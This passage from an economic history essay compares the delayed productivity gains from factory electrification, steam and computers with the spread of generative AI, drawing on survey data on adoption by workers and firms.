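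| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 127 | 2.4% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146 | 1.4% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 167 | 1.3% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 187 | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 322 | 5.6% |

Electricity's share of factory power rose by 20 percentage points in the 1900s, 28 in the 1910s and 25 in the 1920s, but productivity growth sped up only in the 1920s. American factories produced 64 per cent more in 1929 than in 1919, with about 5 per cent fewer hours of work.

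Giving each worker more equipment does not fully explain the improvement either. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital, which had fallen in every decade since 1879, rose by about half in the 1920s.

Horsepower figures don't distinguish between a motor that turns an old line shaft and one in a new single-storey plant. This may be why the first half of the conversion had so little visible effect. Nobody collected national figures on which type of drive factories used, so Devine inferred the dates from other evidence, such as engineers' debates and the design of machine tools. He concluded that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War. In 1926 a General Electric engineer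 still thought it hard to say which method was better without knowing the operating conditions. Some older plants kept their electrically driven line shafts until the 1960s.

### The causes of the delay

David's main explanation is that old factories still worked. An owner who has already paid for a factory compares the cost of running it with the cost of building and running a new one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old mill makes a roll of cloth for 90 cents in wages, materials and power. A new electric mill could make it for 75 cents, but the owner would also have to recover 25 cents a roll for the building and machines. That brings the total to 100 cents, so it makes sense to keep the old mill. A newcomer would have to pay for a building and machines either way. If those cost 20 cents a roll for a mill of the old design, its cloth would cost 110 cents, so the newcomer would build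 the electric one.

On this account, the better technology spreads as old plants wear out and new ones are built, so a slow conversion need not mean that owners were ignorant or stubborn. The technology should therefore spread fastest in growing industries. Devine found the same pattern among the customers of electric utilities. The utilities had more success selling power to firms building new premises than to firms that already had their own generators, because few manufacturers would write off working equipment early.

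The price of electricity also held electrification back. In 1909 nearly two-thirds of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that manufacturers generated on site, which was an expensive way to start electrifying, particularly for a small firm. Steam turbines then made large power stations much cheaper to run, and longer transmission lines let each station serve more customers. David and Wright note that utilities also largely escaped regulation by individual towns, which made it easier to raise money for regional networks. The real price of utilities' electricity fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917, and by 1919 factories were buying the electricity for 57 per cent of their motor capacity.

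David also attributes the delay to a shortage of know-how. At first, few architects and engineers had experience designing factories around electric power, and a firm that installed motors badly could gain very little. The Detroit Edison Company dealt with this in 1905 by lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering and installation for free. To sell more electricity, its sales department, under Sarah Sheridan, in effect advised manufacturers on how to run a factory.

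Devine adds that the machines themselves had to change. Toolmakers had long built them with pulleys for belts, and bolting a motor to such a machine sometimes improved it only slightly. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their product line for individual motors. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

Several of these obstacles eased at roughly the same time. Electricity became cheap during the First World War, but David and Wright suspect that the war also held back investment in new plant. Conditions for building were then good in the 1920s. If the war did delay investment, some of the surge was work that manufacturers would otherwise have done a few years earlier, and the break around 1919 looks sharper than the underlying change in technology.

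### How much of the surge came from electricity?

The growth in manufacturing output per hour in the 1920s is difficult to explain by the spread of motors alone. If every factory that went electric gained 25 per cent in output per hour, the middle of Crocker's range, and the electric share of horsepower matched the share of factories that had gone electric, the rise in that share from 53 to 78 per cent would have raised manufacturing output per hour by between 5 and 6 per cent. The actual rise was 72 per cent. The same calculation gives a slightly larger gain for the 1910s, when growth was slowest.

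This is a rough calculation, since horsepower is a poor guide to output. But it does show that the later conversions must have been worth far more than the early ones, or that something else happened in the 1920s, and probably both.

David compared industries and roughly estimated that growth in the capacity of electric motors, running on power that factories bought or generated themselves, could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing's total factor productivity. That is a large effect for one technology, but it leaves half of the acceleration to other causes. The effect of the motors is also hard to separate from that of the rebuilding that came with them. Industries that were doing well for other reasons would have had more money for new motors, so higher productivity may partly explain the spread of motors.

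Higher wages are one likely cause. Immigration from Europe had brought more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, but the war interrupted it and new laws in the early 1920s cut it off. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to general prices, than ten years before. David and Wright argue that employers responded by raising hiring standards and keeping workers longer, which suited electrified plants because an unreliable worker could disrupt the whole flow of production.

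Productivity growth accelerated in thirteen of the fourteen main branches of manufacturing. This suggests a common cause rather than several unconnected inventions, but that cause could have been higher wages, which affected every branch, instead of electricity. If employers had merely replaced expensive workers with machines, output per worker would have risen while output per unit of capital fell. In the 1920s, however, industries that improved on one measure tended to improve on the other. Output per unit of capital also rose more in industries that had electrified more, and that relationship strengthened over the decade. Higher wages therefore seem to have added to electricity's effect rather than caused the acceleration alone.

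Better management is harder to rule out as a cause of the gains. Devine's longer study cites the business historian Alfred Chandler, who wrote that large companies run by salaried managers matured in the same years. In the early 1920s Ford cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Electric motors helped speed up the work inside the factory, but Ford's control of mines, shipping and rail freight helped speed up the rest.

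### Faster gains in single factories and in other countries

Crocker's manufacturers were reporting large gains by 1901, nearly twenty years before the national figures improved. Their reports are weak evidence because firms disappointed by their motors were less likely to speak at a meeting of engineers. But they suggest that a factory did not need decades to benefit once its owner had reorganised it. The national gains came late mostly because it took a long time for enough owners to reorganise their factories.

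Another reason small firms could gain quickly is that some had no old system of shafts to write off. David and Wright draw on Ryoshin Minami's history of power in Japanese industry, in which he found that weaving factories with electric motors were more profitable than those with steam or petroleum engines in both 1910 and 1926. Many small Japanese workshops had never had an engine, so a small motor let them go straight from hand looms to power looms.

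David and Wright compare yearly growth of total factor productivity in manufacturing in the two countries and in Britain:

| Country | Before | During the surge | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% (1909–19) | 5.3% (1919–29) | just under 2% (1929–37) |
| Japan | 2.2% (1908–20) | 4.3% (1920–30) | 2.2% (1930–38) |
| Britain | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–37) | – |

Growth sped up in the United States, Britain and Japan, which David and Wright take as support for the idea that electricity had broad effects. Britain was late to build large regional power networks. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British manufacturing was about as electrified as American manufacturing. Japanese cotton spinners were using electric motors by 1903, and by 1930 Japan had gone further than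 the United States in replacing steam. Latecomers could copy a design that the pioneers had spent years working out.

The size of the gain seems to have depended on more than the technology. British factories became about as electrified as American ones, but their productivity grew little more than a third as fast during the surge. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to the American workforce. More Americans were finishing high school, and employers wanted people who could follow instructions and learn one new routine after another. American firms also had long experience of coping with high wages.

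The Japanese evidence is less secure than it looks in the table. The surge disappears in older estimates by Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky, which show manufacturing productivity growing more slowly in the 1920s than in the years before and after. David and Wright reasonably prefer Minami's figures because he adjusted for changes in working hours and in how intensively factories used their equipment.

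Ristuccia and Solomou's finding that electric power brought no general productivity boost across five countries is therefore plausible. The similar timing of the productivity acceleration in three countries is weak evidence of a common technological cause, because those years also followed a world war. The detailed American evidence is much stronger, because it connects electrification with gains across industries within one country and because engineers described how those gains came about. It seems safest to say that electricity made a large rise in productivity possible, and that wages, schooling, management and investment determined how much each country gained.

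### Steam was slower still

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam added to British labour productivity growth in each period after that. He applied growth accounting, the method economists use to calculate total factor productivity, to a single technology. The method adds the effect of more steam equipment per worker to the effect of more efficient equipment, and weights both by steam's share of the economy. Crafts counted railways and steamships as well as engines in factories and mines.

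| Period | Steam's contribution to yearly growth in British labour productivity |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.2 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.4 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.3 |

Steam's contribution to growth peaked eighty to a hundred years after Watt's patent. Even then it was only 0.4 percentage points a year, though many people regard steam as the cause of the industrial revolution. Growth accounting may understate the contribution somewhat, because it leaves out indirect gains, such as the improvement if railways allowed a manufacturer to serve a national market and so build a bigger and better factory.

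Steam's delay had different causes from electricity's. Devine points out that American manufacturers did not have to redesign their factories much when they moved from water power to steam, because a steam engine could turn the same shafts as a water wheel. Steam spread slowly mainly because early engines burned so much coal that a water wheel was often cheaper. More efficient high-pressure engines came into wide use in Britain only around the middle of the nineteenth century. Of the two technologies, only electricity is good evidence that firms take decades to reorganise, though writers sometimes cite both as proof.

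### Where the forty years come from

The usual estimate of a forty-year delay is measured from Edison's first sales of power in 1882 to the productivity surge of the 1920s. Other starting dates are just as defensible and give much shorter delays. Electric motors supplied only 5 per cent of factory power in 1899, twenty years before the surge began, and the price of electricity fell only about five years before it. Japanese spinners were using electric motors by 1903, and according to Minami's figures, productivity growth in Japanese manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, about two decades later.

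In a longer version of his paper, David (1989) warned against taking the parallel between electric power and computers too literally. The American case supports a prediction of delay only where producers must rebuild their operations. Some new tools fit into existing work, as the electric motor did for small printers who used it to replace a steam engine. For AI, even the starting date is unclear. The release of ChatGPT might correspond to Edison's first sales in 1882, when motors were still weak and current was scarce, or to the years around 1914, when factories could buy cheap power and engineers had already worked out how to use it.

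## Computers: the missing productivity and the short boom

David compared the computer with the dynamo to explain a puzzle that another economist, Robert Solow, had described in a book review for the *New York Times*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Solow, 1987). The book said there was no need to show that new technology had changed the pattern of productivity growth. Solow thought its writers, like everyone else, were embarrassed that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan, during what felt like a technological revolution. Economists now call this the Solow paradox.

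In the United States, growth in output per hour fell by nearly half after 1973, doubled in the mid-1990s, and halved again about nine years later.

| Period | Yearly growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 2.8% |
| 1973–95 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1% |
| 2004–12 | just over 1.5% |

The first two figures come from *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007). The third is calculated from the official index on the *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* page of FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, and the last comes from *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013). The figures cover slightly different parts of the economy, but the pattern is too strong for that to matter much. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity growth averaged 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to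 2019 and has averaged 2.2 per cent since.

Had output per hour kept growing at 2.8 per cent a year instead of slowing to 1.5 per cent, it would have been about a third higher by 1995.

### Why the gains were missing

Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the usual explanations for the paradox, beginning with the claim that computers were not "everywhere" in any sense that matters for growth. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, had already estimated computers' contribution using growth accounting, which weights an input's growth by its share of income. Between 1970 and 1992, American businesses' stock of computers grew by almost 28 per cent a year, but computers accounted for only about 0.6 per cent of business income, so they added only 0.16 percentage points a year to growth. In 1980–92 they added 0.21 points. Productivity growth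 had fallen by about 1.5 points in the early 1970s, so computers could have been excellent investments and still have offset very little of the slowdown.

This method assumes that computers earn the same return as other equipment. Oliner and Sichel also tried several much more generous assumptions, but none raised the contribution of computers to 0.4 points a year. In the most extreme, every dollar that capital earned for its owner came with more than two dollars of benefit to other people, which raised the contribution to 0.32 points. They also used the economist Alan Krueger's finding that people who used a computer at work earned up to 15 per cent more. The share of workers who used one rose by about 13 percentage points between 1984 and 1989. If all the extra pay reflected extra output, computers added 0.38 points a year.

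Computers also lost value unusually fast, about 24 per cent a year, so firms had to spend most of what the machines earned on replacing them. Oliner and Sichel illustrate why this matters with an imaginary machine that doubles US output but lasts only a year and costs as much to replace as it produces. The machine would raise measured output without making anyone better off. After subtracting the loss in value, they estimate that computers contributed 0.06 points a year.

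Another explanation is that computers added a lot of output that statisticians failed to count. A cash machine lets people withdraw money at midnight, for example, but this convenience may never appear in a bank's measured output. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* notes that economists have long thought output poorly measured in services. But if statisticians miss the same fraction of output every year, they understate the level of output but not its growth rate. To explain the whole slowdown, uncounted output would have had to grow to about a third of measured output by 1995. Martin Baily and Robert Gordon concluded in 1988 that growing errors explained only a small part of the slowdown. Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman were more worried in 1996, because they found the slowest productivity growth among unincorporated businesses, where output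 is hardest to measure. Statisticians probably missed some output, but it is hard to believe that they missed enough to explain the whole slowdown.

David's explanation was that firms had not yet reorganised. The best-known evidence for this is Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Computing Productivity* (2003), which followed 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994 and compared growth in each firm's computer stock with growth in its output and productivity. Computers' contribution over a single year was about what a normal return on their cost would imply, but over five to seven years it was up to five times as large.

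Machines that lose a quarter of their value each year should not become more useful with age, so something else must explain why their measured effect grew. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think firms were also making other large investments, such as new ways of organising work, that took years and mostly did not appear in their accounts. If so, part of the long-run gain is a return on those investments rather than on the computers. Some of the apparent growth could also come from measurement error, because errors in a firm's records of its computers can obscure a one-year change but matter less over seven years.

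Their work on how firms organise themselves bears more directly on David's argument. According to AcaWiki's summary of that research, *Beyond the productivity paradox*, firms that combined investment in information technology (IT) with decentralised work practices were about 5 per cent more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how people worked could end up worse off than if they had done nothing. This is consistent with David's comparison of computers to electric motors attached to the old line shafts. However, firms chose whether to reorganise, so the difference may arise because well-run firms were more likely both to buy computers and to trust their employees with decisions.

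New firms may have done some of the adjusting. Esposito and Zhang (2026), who both work at the AI company micro1, calculate in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that firms that first hired anyone in 1978 or later provided 42 per cent of US payroll jobs by 1998. Older firms lost 5.7 million jobs over the same period. This fits the history of electricity, where newcomers had no old factory to write off. But young firms replace old ones in any period, and the 42 per cent includes jobs at new firms of every kind, including restaurants and building companies. A comparison with a similar period without computers would make the evidence stronger.

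The remaining explanation was that computers were less useful than people claimed. Paul Krugman wrote in 1993 that either the technology was not as good as its reputation or its effects had yet to arrive. Jorgenson and colleagues record that he leaned towards the first view and worried that productivity growth might even decline. In 1998 Gordon argued that the problem lay with computers themselves. He thought that extra speed and memory brought diminishing benefits, and that much of what people did on computers at work produced nothing. He pointed out that most computers were in industries other than manufacturing, and that productivity growth in those industries had slowed between 1993 and 1997.

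Of these explanations, the small stock of computers best accounts for what Solow saw in 1987, because it would hold even if every computer were highly productive. It does not rule out the others, and slow reorganisation could also help explain why firms kept their stock small for so long. The accounting could not predict what would happen once firms bought many more computers.

### The boom nobody saw coming

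Oliner and Sichel also predicted in 1994 that rapid growth in purchases of computers and software would probably not, by itself, raise economic growth by much. Productivity growth rose sharply about a year later.

The official figures did not show it at first. In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour had grown by 0.8 per cent in 1996. A year later it had raised the figure to 1.9 per cent, and by 2007 to 2.7 per cent. Anyone who used the first estimate to argue that computers still weren't raising productivity was relying on a figure less than a third as large as the 2007 one. In 1997 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress, predicted productivity growth of 1.2 per cent a year for the next decade. In 2001 it predicted 2.7 per cent. Solow changed his mind too. "You can now see computers in the productivity statistics," he told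 the *New York Times* in March 2000.

Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much of the boom came from IT, which in this research means computers, software and communications equipment. Part of the effect came from making IT. If a chip factory doubles its output with the same workers and machines, national productivity rises even if no other firm uses the chips. Another part came from using IT, as other firms gave each worker more of it. The remainder, after subtracting the contribution of other inputs, is growth in total factor productivity in the rest of the economy.

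Jorgenson and colleagues split the boom into two periods and compared each with 1973–95, when output per hour grew 1.49 per cent a year on their measure.

| | 1995–2000 | 2000–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output per hour | 2.70% | 3.09% |
| Increase over 1973–95 | 1.21 points | 1.60 points |
| Share of the increase due to making and using IT | almost 80% | 24% |

In the first half, greater use of IT added 0.61 points and more efficient IT production added another 0.34. The usual explanation starts with chipmakers, who roughly doubled the number of components on a chip every year or two. IT prices fell by 3.3 per cent a year between 1987 and 1995, and then by 7.3 per cent a year until 2000. Firms responded by buying much more IT in place of other things, and growth in IT investment rose from 13.5 to 22 per cent a year. By 2000, IT made up about a third of all business investment in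 equipment, software and buildings, a large enough share to matter in growth accounting.

In 2000 Oliner and Sichel calculated that the use of IT had added 1.1 percentage points a year to output growth in 1996–99, about five times their earlier figure for the 1980s. Part of the difference arose because the new figure also covered software and communications equipment, while the earlier one covered only computer hardware.

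Gordon still disagreed about what the boom meant. In 2000 he attributed a sizeable part of it to the business cycle, since output per hour often rises when demand is strong. He attributed the rest, about 0.64 percentage points a year, to making and using computers, and found no sign that computers had made the rest of the economy more efficient. Jorgenson and colleagues reply that standard theory predicts this pattern when one kind of equipment gets much cheaper. They are right, but this explanation weakens the case of computer enthusiasts, because a gain that comes entirely from buying more machines at lower prices should fade when prices stop falling so fast.

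### What happened after 2000

The second half of the boom is harder to explain. Internet shares crashed in 2000 and growth in IT investment dropped to 1.7 per cent a year, yet productivity growth sped up. IT accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement on the 1973–95 rate. Most of the rest came from other equipment and from total factor productivity outside the IT industry.

Equipment per hour of work rose in those years, even though business investment shrank slightly, because people worked fewer hours in total. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) discuss a popular explanation of this kind, that firms restructured and cut costs to raise their profits. The gains from layoffs can be large, but they are one-time gains.

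The rise in total factor productivity may instead have been a delayed result of reorganising around the computers of the 1990s. Susanto Basu and John Fernald found some support for this in a link between an industry's productivity growth and its earlier investment in IT. But growth accounting measures total factor productivity as a remainder, so it can't separate the late benefits of computers from the effects of tougher competition or a temporary upswing. The share of the boom attributed to IT therefore depends heavily on whether one counts only the direct effects, which explain most of the increase before 2000 and a minority of it afterwards.

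Then the boom ended. Byrne and colleagues estimate that making and using IT added 0.64 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 2004 and 2012, slightly less than in 1974–95. This was still more than a third of all productivity growth, although the IT industry never made up as much as 7 per cent of business output.

Some of the decline had little to do with technology, because many American firms moved production of computers and chips abroad. The share of US business output that came from making hardware fell by more than 70 per cent from its peak in 2000. When an Asian factory becomes more efficient at making laptops, the gain counts towards another country's productivity, although American buyers still get cheaper laptops.

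Estimates for this period also vary widely. ITIF (2016), a technology think tank in Washington, cites a calculation by David Byrne and Carol Corrado that IT added 1.4 points a year to productivity growth between 2004 and 2014. That is more than twice the other figure, and Byrne worked on both. Total productivity growth was only about half a point a year in 2010–15. If IT was still adding anything like 1.4 points by then, productivity in the rest of the economy must have been falling. That is possible, but it would be strange for five years in a row.

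Forecasters were slow to recognise both the start and the end of the boom. In February 2007 Jorgenson and colleagues predicted productivity growth of about 2.5 per cent a year for the next decade and saw little evidence of a return to the low rates of the 1970s and 1980s. According to later figures, that return had begun around 2004. Gordon's much lower forecast, made in 2006, was closer to the actual rate.

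### Computers or a flush toilet

Gordon's argument about computers was always partly historical. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he compared computing with the inventions of the late nineteenth century, above all electricity, indoor plumbing and the internal combustion engine. He asked readers to choose between keeping running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a laptop with internet access, but nothing invented since, and keeping everything invented up to 2012, including Facebook and the iPad, but giving up running water and indoor toilets. Under the second option, they would have to carry their water in and their waste out. He expected nearly everyone to choose the first.

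Gordon argues more carefully that many of the older improvements could happen only once. Travel went from the pace of a horse to the speed of a jet and then stopped getting faster. Central heating and air conditioning brought houses to a comfortable temperature, leaving little to improve. He thinks the computer's main effect on growth was another one-off gain that lasted about a decade.

The toilet question is less fair than it looks because it compares the entire value of plumbing with ten years of additions to computing. Someone who had to choose between plumbing and *all* computers, including those that run hospitals, banks and the water system itself, might find the choice harder. The question also measures how much people would miss something, rather than how much it adds to growth. Most people would give up their computer before salt, for example, even though they don't expect salt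 to raise productivity.

A better reply is that computing may raise productivity in more than one wave. Byrne and colleagues accept that the figures up to 2012 support Gordon, but point out that the 1987 figures would have supported the same conclusion about the personal computer. Personal computers arrived in the early 1980s and productivity rose in the mid-1990s, so the benefits of smartphones and constant connection might also come late. They add that chips were still improving quickly, and that official price figures had probably understated this. Their central forecast was modest productivity growth of 1.8 per cent a year, with 2.5 per cent possible if things went well.

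Growth averaged only 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019, with no sign of a second wave, which fits Gordon's view better. Supporters of the reply can also repeat it after every disappointment, so it would be more useful if they said how long they were prepared to wait. Still, current AI runs on later versions of the same chips. If AI does raise productivity a lot, historians could reasonably call it the second wave of computing, and Gordon will have been wrong about computers.

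### Which half of the story to use

In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, published in June, Krugman (2026) names the writers Azeem Azhar and John Burn-Murdoch as "smart observers" who have relied heavily on comparing AI with electrification. He thinks electrification is a good choice, because it helped economists understand and predict the late payoff from computers. But he argues for giving equal weight to the disappointingly early end of the computer boom and to the long boom after the Second World War, which had no radical new technology behind it.

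Writers who use electricity to argue that AI's benefits will come late usually imply that those benefits will also last. Computers' benefits came late too, but the faster growth they brought did not last. After the computer boom, growth in output per hour returned to its earlier rate, whereas total factor productivity in American manufacturing still grew much faster after the surge of the 1920s than before it. The comparison is rough because the electricity figures cover only manufacturing and a few years of the Depression.

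National productivity figures alone are a poor basis for judging AI. During the postwar boom, output per hour grew by 2.8 per cent a year for 26 years without a new technology to explain it, nearly as fast as in the nine years of the computer boom. A future rise in productivity growth could therefore have causes other than AI. Finding out whether AI caused it would take evidence from individual firms, of the kind Brynjolfsson and Hitt collected.

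Both sides of the argument about AI can cite computers. Solow's sentence was accurate when he wrote it, but people who took it to mean that computers would never raise productivity were proved wrong within about ten years. The missing gains were weak evidence against computers, because computers still made up only 2 per cent of the stock of business equipment and buildings in 1993. Sceptics who point to AI's absence from the productivity figures first have to show that firms use it enough for an effect to be visible.

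The optimists of 2000 made the opposite mistake by assuming that a few very good years would continue. The government planned on the same basis. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office expected a federal deficit of $278 billion in 2007, and four years later it expected a surplus of $573 billion, in large part because of faster productivity growth. The government actually ran a deficit in 2007, though tax cuts and wars contributed a lot to it. Five years of rapid growth from AI would be good evidence that AI is economically valuable, but only weak evidence that growth would stay rapid for the next five.

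By 2004 the boom had left American output per hour about 15 per cent higher than it would have been if growth had continued at the rate of 1987–95. The country kept that gain when growth slowed, because output per hour did not fall back. Computers were plainly transformative by the standard of a general-purpose technology, but even at the height of the boom they brought the United States nowhere near growth of 30 per cent a year.

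## Comparing how fast AI and earlier technologies spread

Computers were missing from the productivity figures of the 1980s partly because businesses owned so few of them. Whether AI should show up in today's figures also depends on how much people use it. Writers disagree about how fast it has spread, even when they cite the same survey, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI company Anthropic, calls the speed of AI's adoption unprecedented. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, says it is quite possible that Americans have taken up generative AI much more slowly than they took up the personal computer.

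Anyone who compares speeds has to pick a starting year and decide whether to count use by workers, households or firms. They also have to decide whether someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as someone who works with it all day.

### A common timeline

Esposito and Zhang try to make the starting years comparable by dividing each technology's history into stages.

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard |
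|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and first power station, 1879–82 | Power line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo, 1896 | – |
| Computers | Microprocessor, 1971 | Apple II and two rival PCs, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 |
| Internet | – | Commercial internet, 1995 | – |
| AI | AlexNet, 2012 | GPT-2, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 |

AlexNet was an image-recognition program whose win in a 2012 contest drew researchers to neural networks, the method behind current AI. GPT-2 was an early language model from OpenAI. Esposito and Zhang count years from the first usable product and take their figures for workers from the Census Bureau and from Bick, Blandin and Deming.

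| Technology | Share of employed adults who used it at work |
|---|---|
| Computers (from 1977) | 25% after 7 years, 37% after 12, 46% after 16, 56% after 26 |
| Internet (from 1995) | 16% after 2 years, 26% after 5, 42% after 6, still 42% after 8 |
| Generative AI (from 2019) | 33% after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

On this timeline, AI has spread through workplaces about as fast as the internet did and more than twice as fast as computers. The pattern at home is similar. Between 39 and 45 per cent of adults used generative AI five to six years after GPT-2's release. Home internet access reached that level in its fifth year, PC ownership in its 22nd and electric service in its 26th.

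Firms have been slower than their workers to adopt AI. By October 2026, 24 per cent of American businesses with employees used it. Esposito and Zhang compare this with the 25 per cent of workers who used a computer in 1984, and with the tenth of factory power that electric motors supplied eight years after the Niagara line opened. These are shares of businesses, workers and factory power, so the similarity between the first two may be a coincidence.

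### What happens when the starting year moves

Readers can use Esposito and Zhang's own dates to check how much the choice of stage affects the result. Computer use at work reached 46 per cent in 1993, and AI use reached 45 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

| Counting from | Computers | AI | How much faster AI was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 22 years | 13.5 years | 1.6 times |
| First usable product | 16 years | 7 years | 2.3 times |
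| Mass standard | 12 years | 3.5 years | 3.4 times |

AI spread faster than the earlier technologies whichever stage the count starts from, but its lead roughly doubles from the first row of the table to the last. People therefore start with ChatGPT if they want AI to look fast, and can start in 2012 if they want it to look ordinary.

GPT-2 is a doubtful choice for a first usable product. OpenAI initially released only a small version, and using it took some programming, whereas shops sold the Apple II to the general public. A later date would make AI look faster. But 1977 is late for computers at work, because the Census Bureau asked about any computer, including a terminal connected to a mainframe, and American organisations had been buying computers since 1951. Counting from then, computers took 42 years to reach 46 per cent. The date for electricity is late too. Counting from the first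 factory motors in 1883, electricity took 21 years rather than eight to supply a tenth of factory power.

The comparison with the internet depends most on the choice of start date. Internet use at work reached 42 per cent six years after 1995. That is about as fast as AI has spread if we count from GPT-2, but much slower if we count from ChatGPT. The release of ChatGPT seems the closer match to 1995, because people without technical training could use a web browser by then, so AI has probably spread somewhat faster than the internet.

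One way to avoid this problem is to ignore starting years and compare how long each technology took to rise between the same two levels of use. AI use at work went from 33 to 45 per cent in about two years. If computer use rose steadily between the Census Bureau's surveys, it took a little over five years to make the same rise, from the spring of 1987 to the summer of 1992. By this measure, AI spread about two and a half times as fast as computers. Internet use made most of the same rise in a single year, between 2000 and 2001, and then stopped growing for two years. AI use could stall in the same way, since the workers most likely to find a use for it have presumably started already.

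### Whose use the surveys count

Bick, Blandin and Deming survey an online panel of Americans aged 18 to 64. Their questionnaire copies the structure of the Census Bureau's monthly household survey, and they weight the answers so that the panel matches that survey on characteristics such as age, education and employment. They explain what generative AI is, then ask people with jobs whether they use it for work. Users also report how many days they used it in the past week and roughly how long they spent on it each day.

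Copying the official survey makes it easier to compare the answers with those Americans gave about computers in 1984. The main weakness is that people who fill in online questionnaires are probably more comfortable with new software than others of the same age and education, and weighting cannot fully correct for that. The Census Bureau collected its 1984 answers through interviews. This difference could explain some of AI's lead over computers, but the lead is too large for it to be the only cause.

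Data on firms' use of AI usually come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau sends it to about 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups and publishes results every two weeks. From September 2023, the bureau asked whether the business had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks, so a builder who used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could truthfully have answered no. In November 2025, the bureau widened the question to cover AI in any business function.

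| Date | Question | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| October 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17% |
| October 2026 | Any business function | 24% |

Nearly all of the jump between October and November 2025 must come from the new wording. Multiplying the growth within each series (2.7-fold under the old question and 1.4-fold under the new one) suggests that AI use among firms grew about 3.8-fold in three years. Joining the two series without adjusting for the new wording would give 6.5-fold. The lower estimate is still fast growth, but it assumes that use in production and use in other functions grew at similar rates.

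AI is used by 45 per cent of workers but only 24 per cent of firms, partly because the Census Bureau's headline figure counts every firm equally, and most American employers have fewer than twenty workers. In an economy of ninety firms with five workers each and ten firms with two hundred each, if all the large firms and fourteen of the small ones used AI, that would be 24 per cent of firms, but they would employ 84 per cent of the workers. Employees also use AI without telling their employers, so whoever fills in the survey for a company may not know about it.

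The share of workers using AI better shows how familiar it has become. The share of firms using it is probably closer to what historians of electricity measured, because a firm that reports using AI has usually made some decision about it, and firms are the ones that have to reorganise.

### Occasional and intensive use

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to claims that AI spread at record speed is that most people used it very little. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. They add that PCs were expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. IBM's first PC cost at least $1,565 in 1981, so someone who bought one probably meant to use it.

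The Census Bureau did not ask in 1984 how long people spent at their computers, so this comparison cannot be exact. But even light computer use would overturn the ranking. If the 25 per cent of workers who used a computer spent just one hour of an eight-hour day on it, computers were involved in about 3 per cent of all work hours, near the top of the range for AI forty years later. At two hours a day, the share would be about 6 per cent. Data-entry clerks and airline booking agents spent most of the day at a screen, so the true figure may well have been higher.

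AI use has grown more intensive since then. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that workers spent 5.7 per cent of work hours using AI in August 2025, although this figure may not be strictly comparable with the first. Measured by hours, AI in its third year after ChatGPT was perhaps level with computers seven years after the Apple II. That is fast, but much less striking than the comparison by number of users.

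Other surveys also show that more people have tried AI than rely on it. Appel and colleagues report that 40 per cent of American employees use AI at work, but that figure comes from a 2025 Gallup poll and includes people who used it only a few times a year. In the same poll, 19 per cent used it at least a few times a week and 8 per cent used it daily.

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor question the significance of the best-known adoption figure, ChatGPT's 100 million users in about two months. They point out that the chart that made it famous compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and with Netflix, which began as a paid service with few titles. They also argue that early use mostly reflects curiosity, since two months is too short for people to change how they work. They note that ChatGPT apparently took another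 year to reach 200 million users. Growth later sped up, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

They give a more striking example, ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nearly a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day. Then, in August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically, and use rose sharply. The episode supports their point that people can ignore a new ability long after it becomes available. It also shows that a change to the product can remove some barriers very quickly, so low use of a feature may not mean that habits are slow to change.

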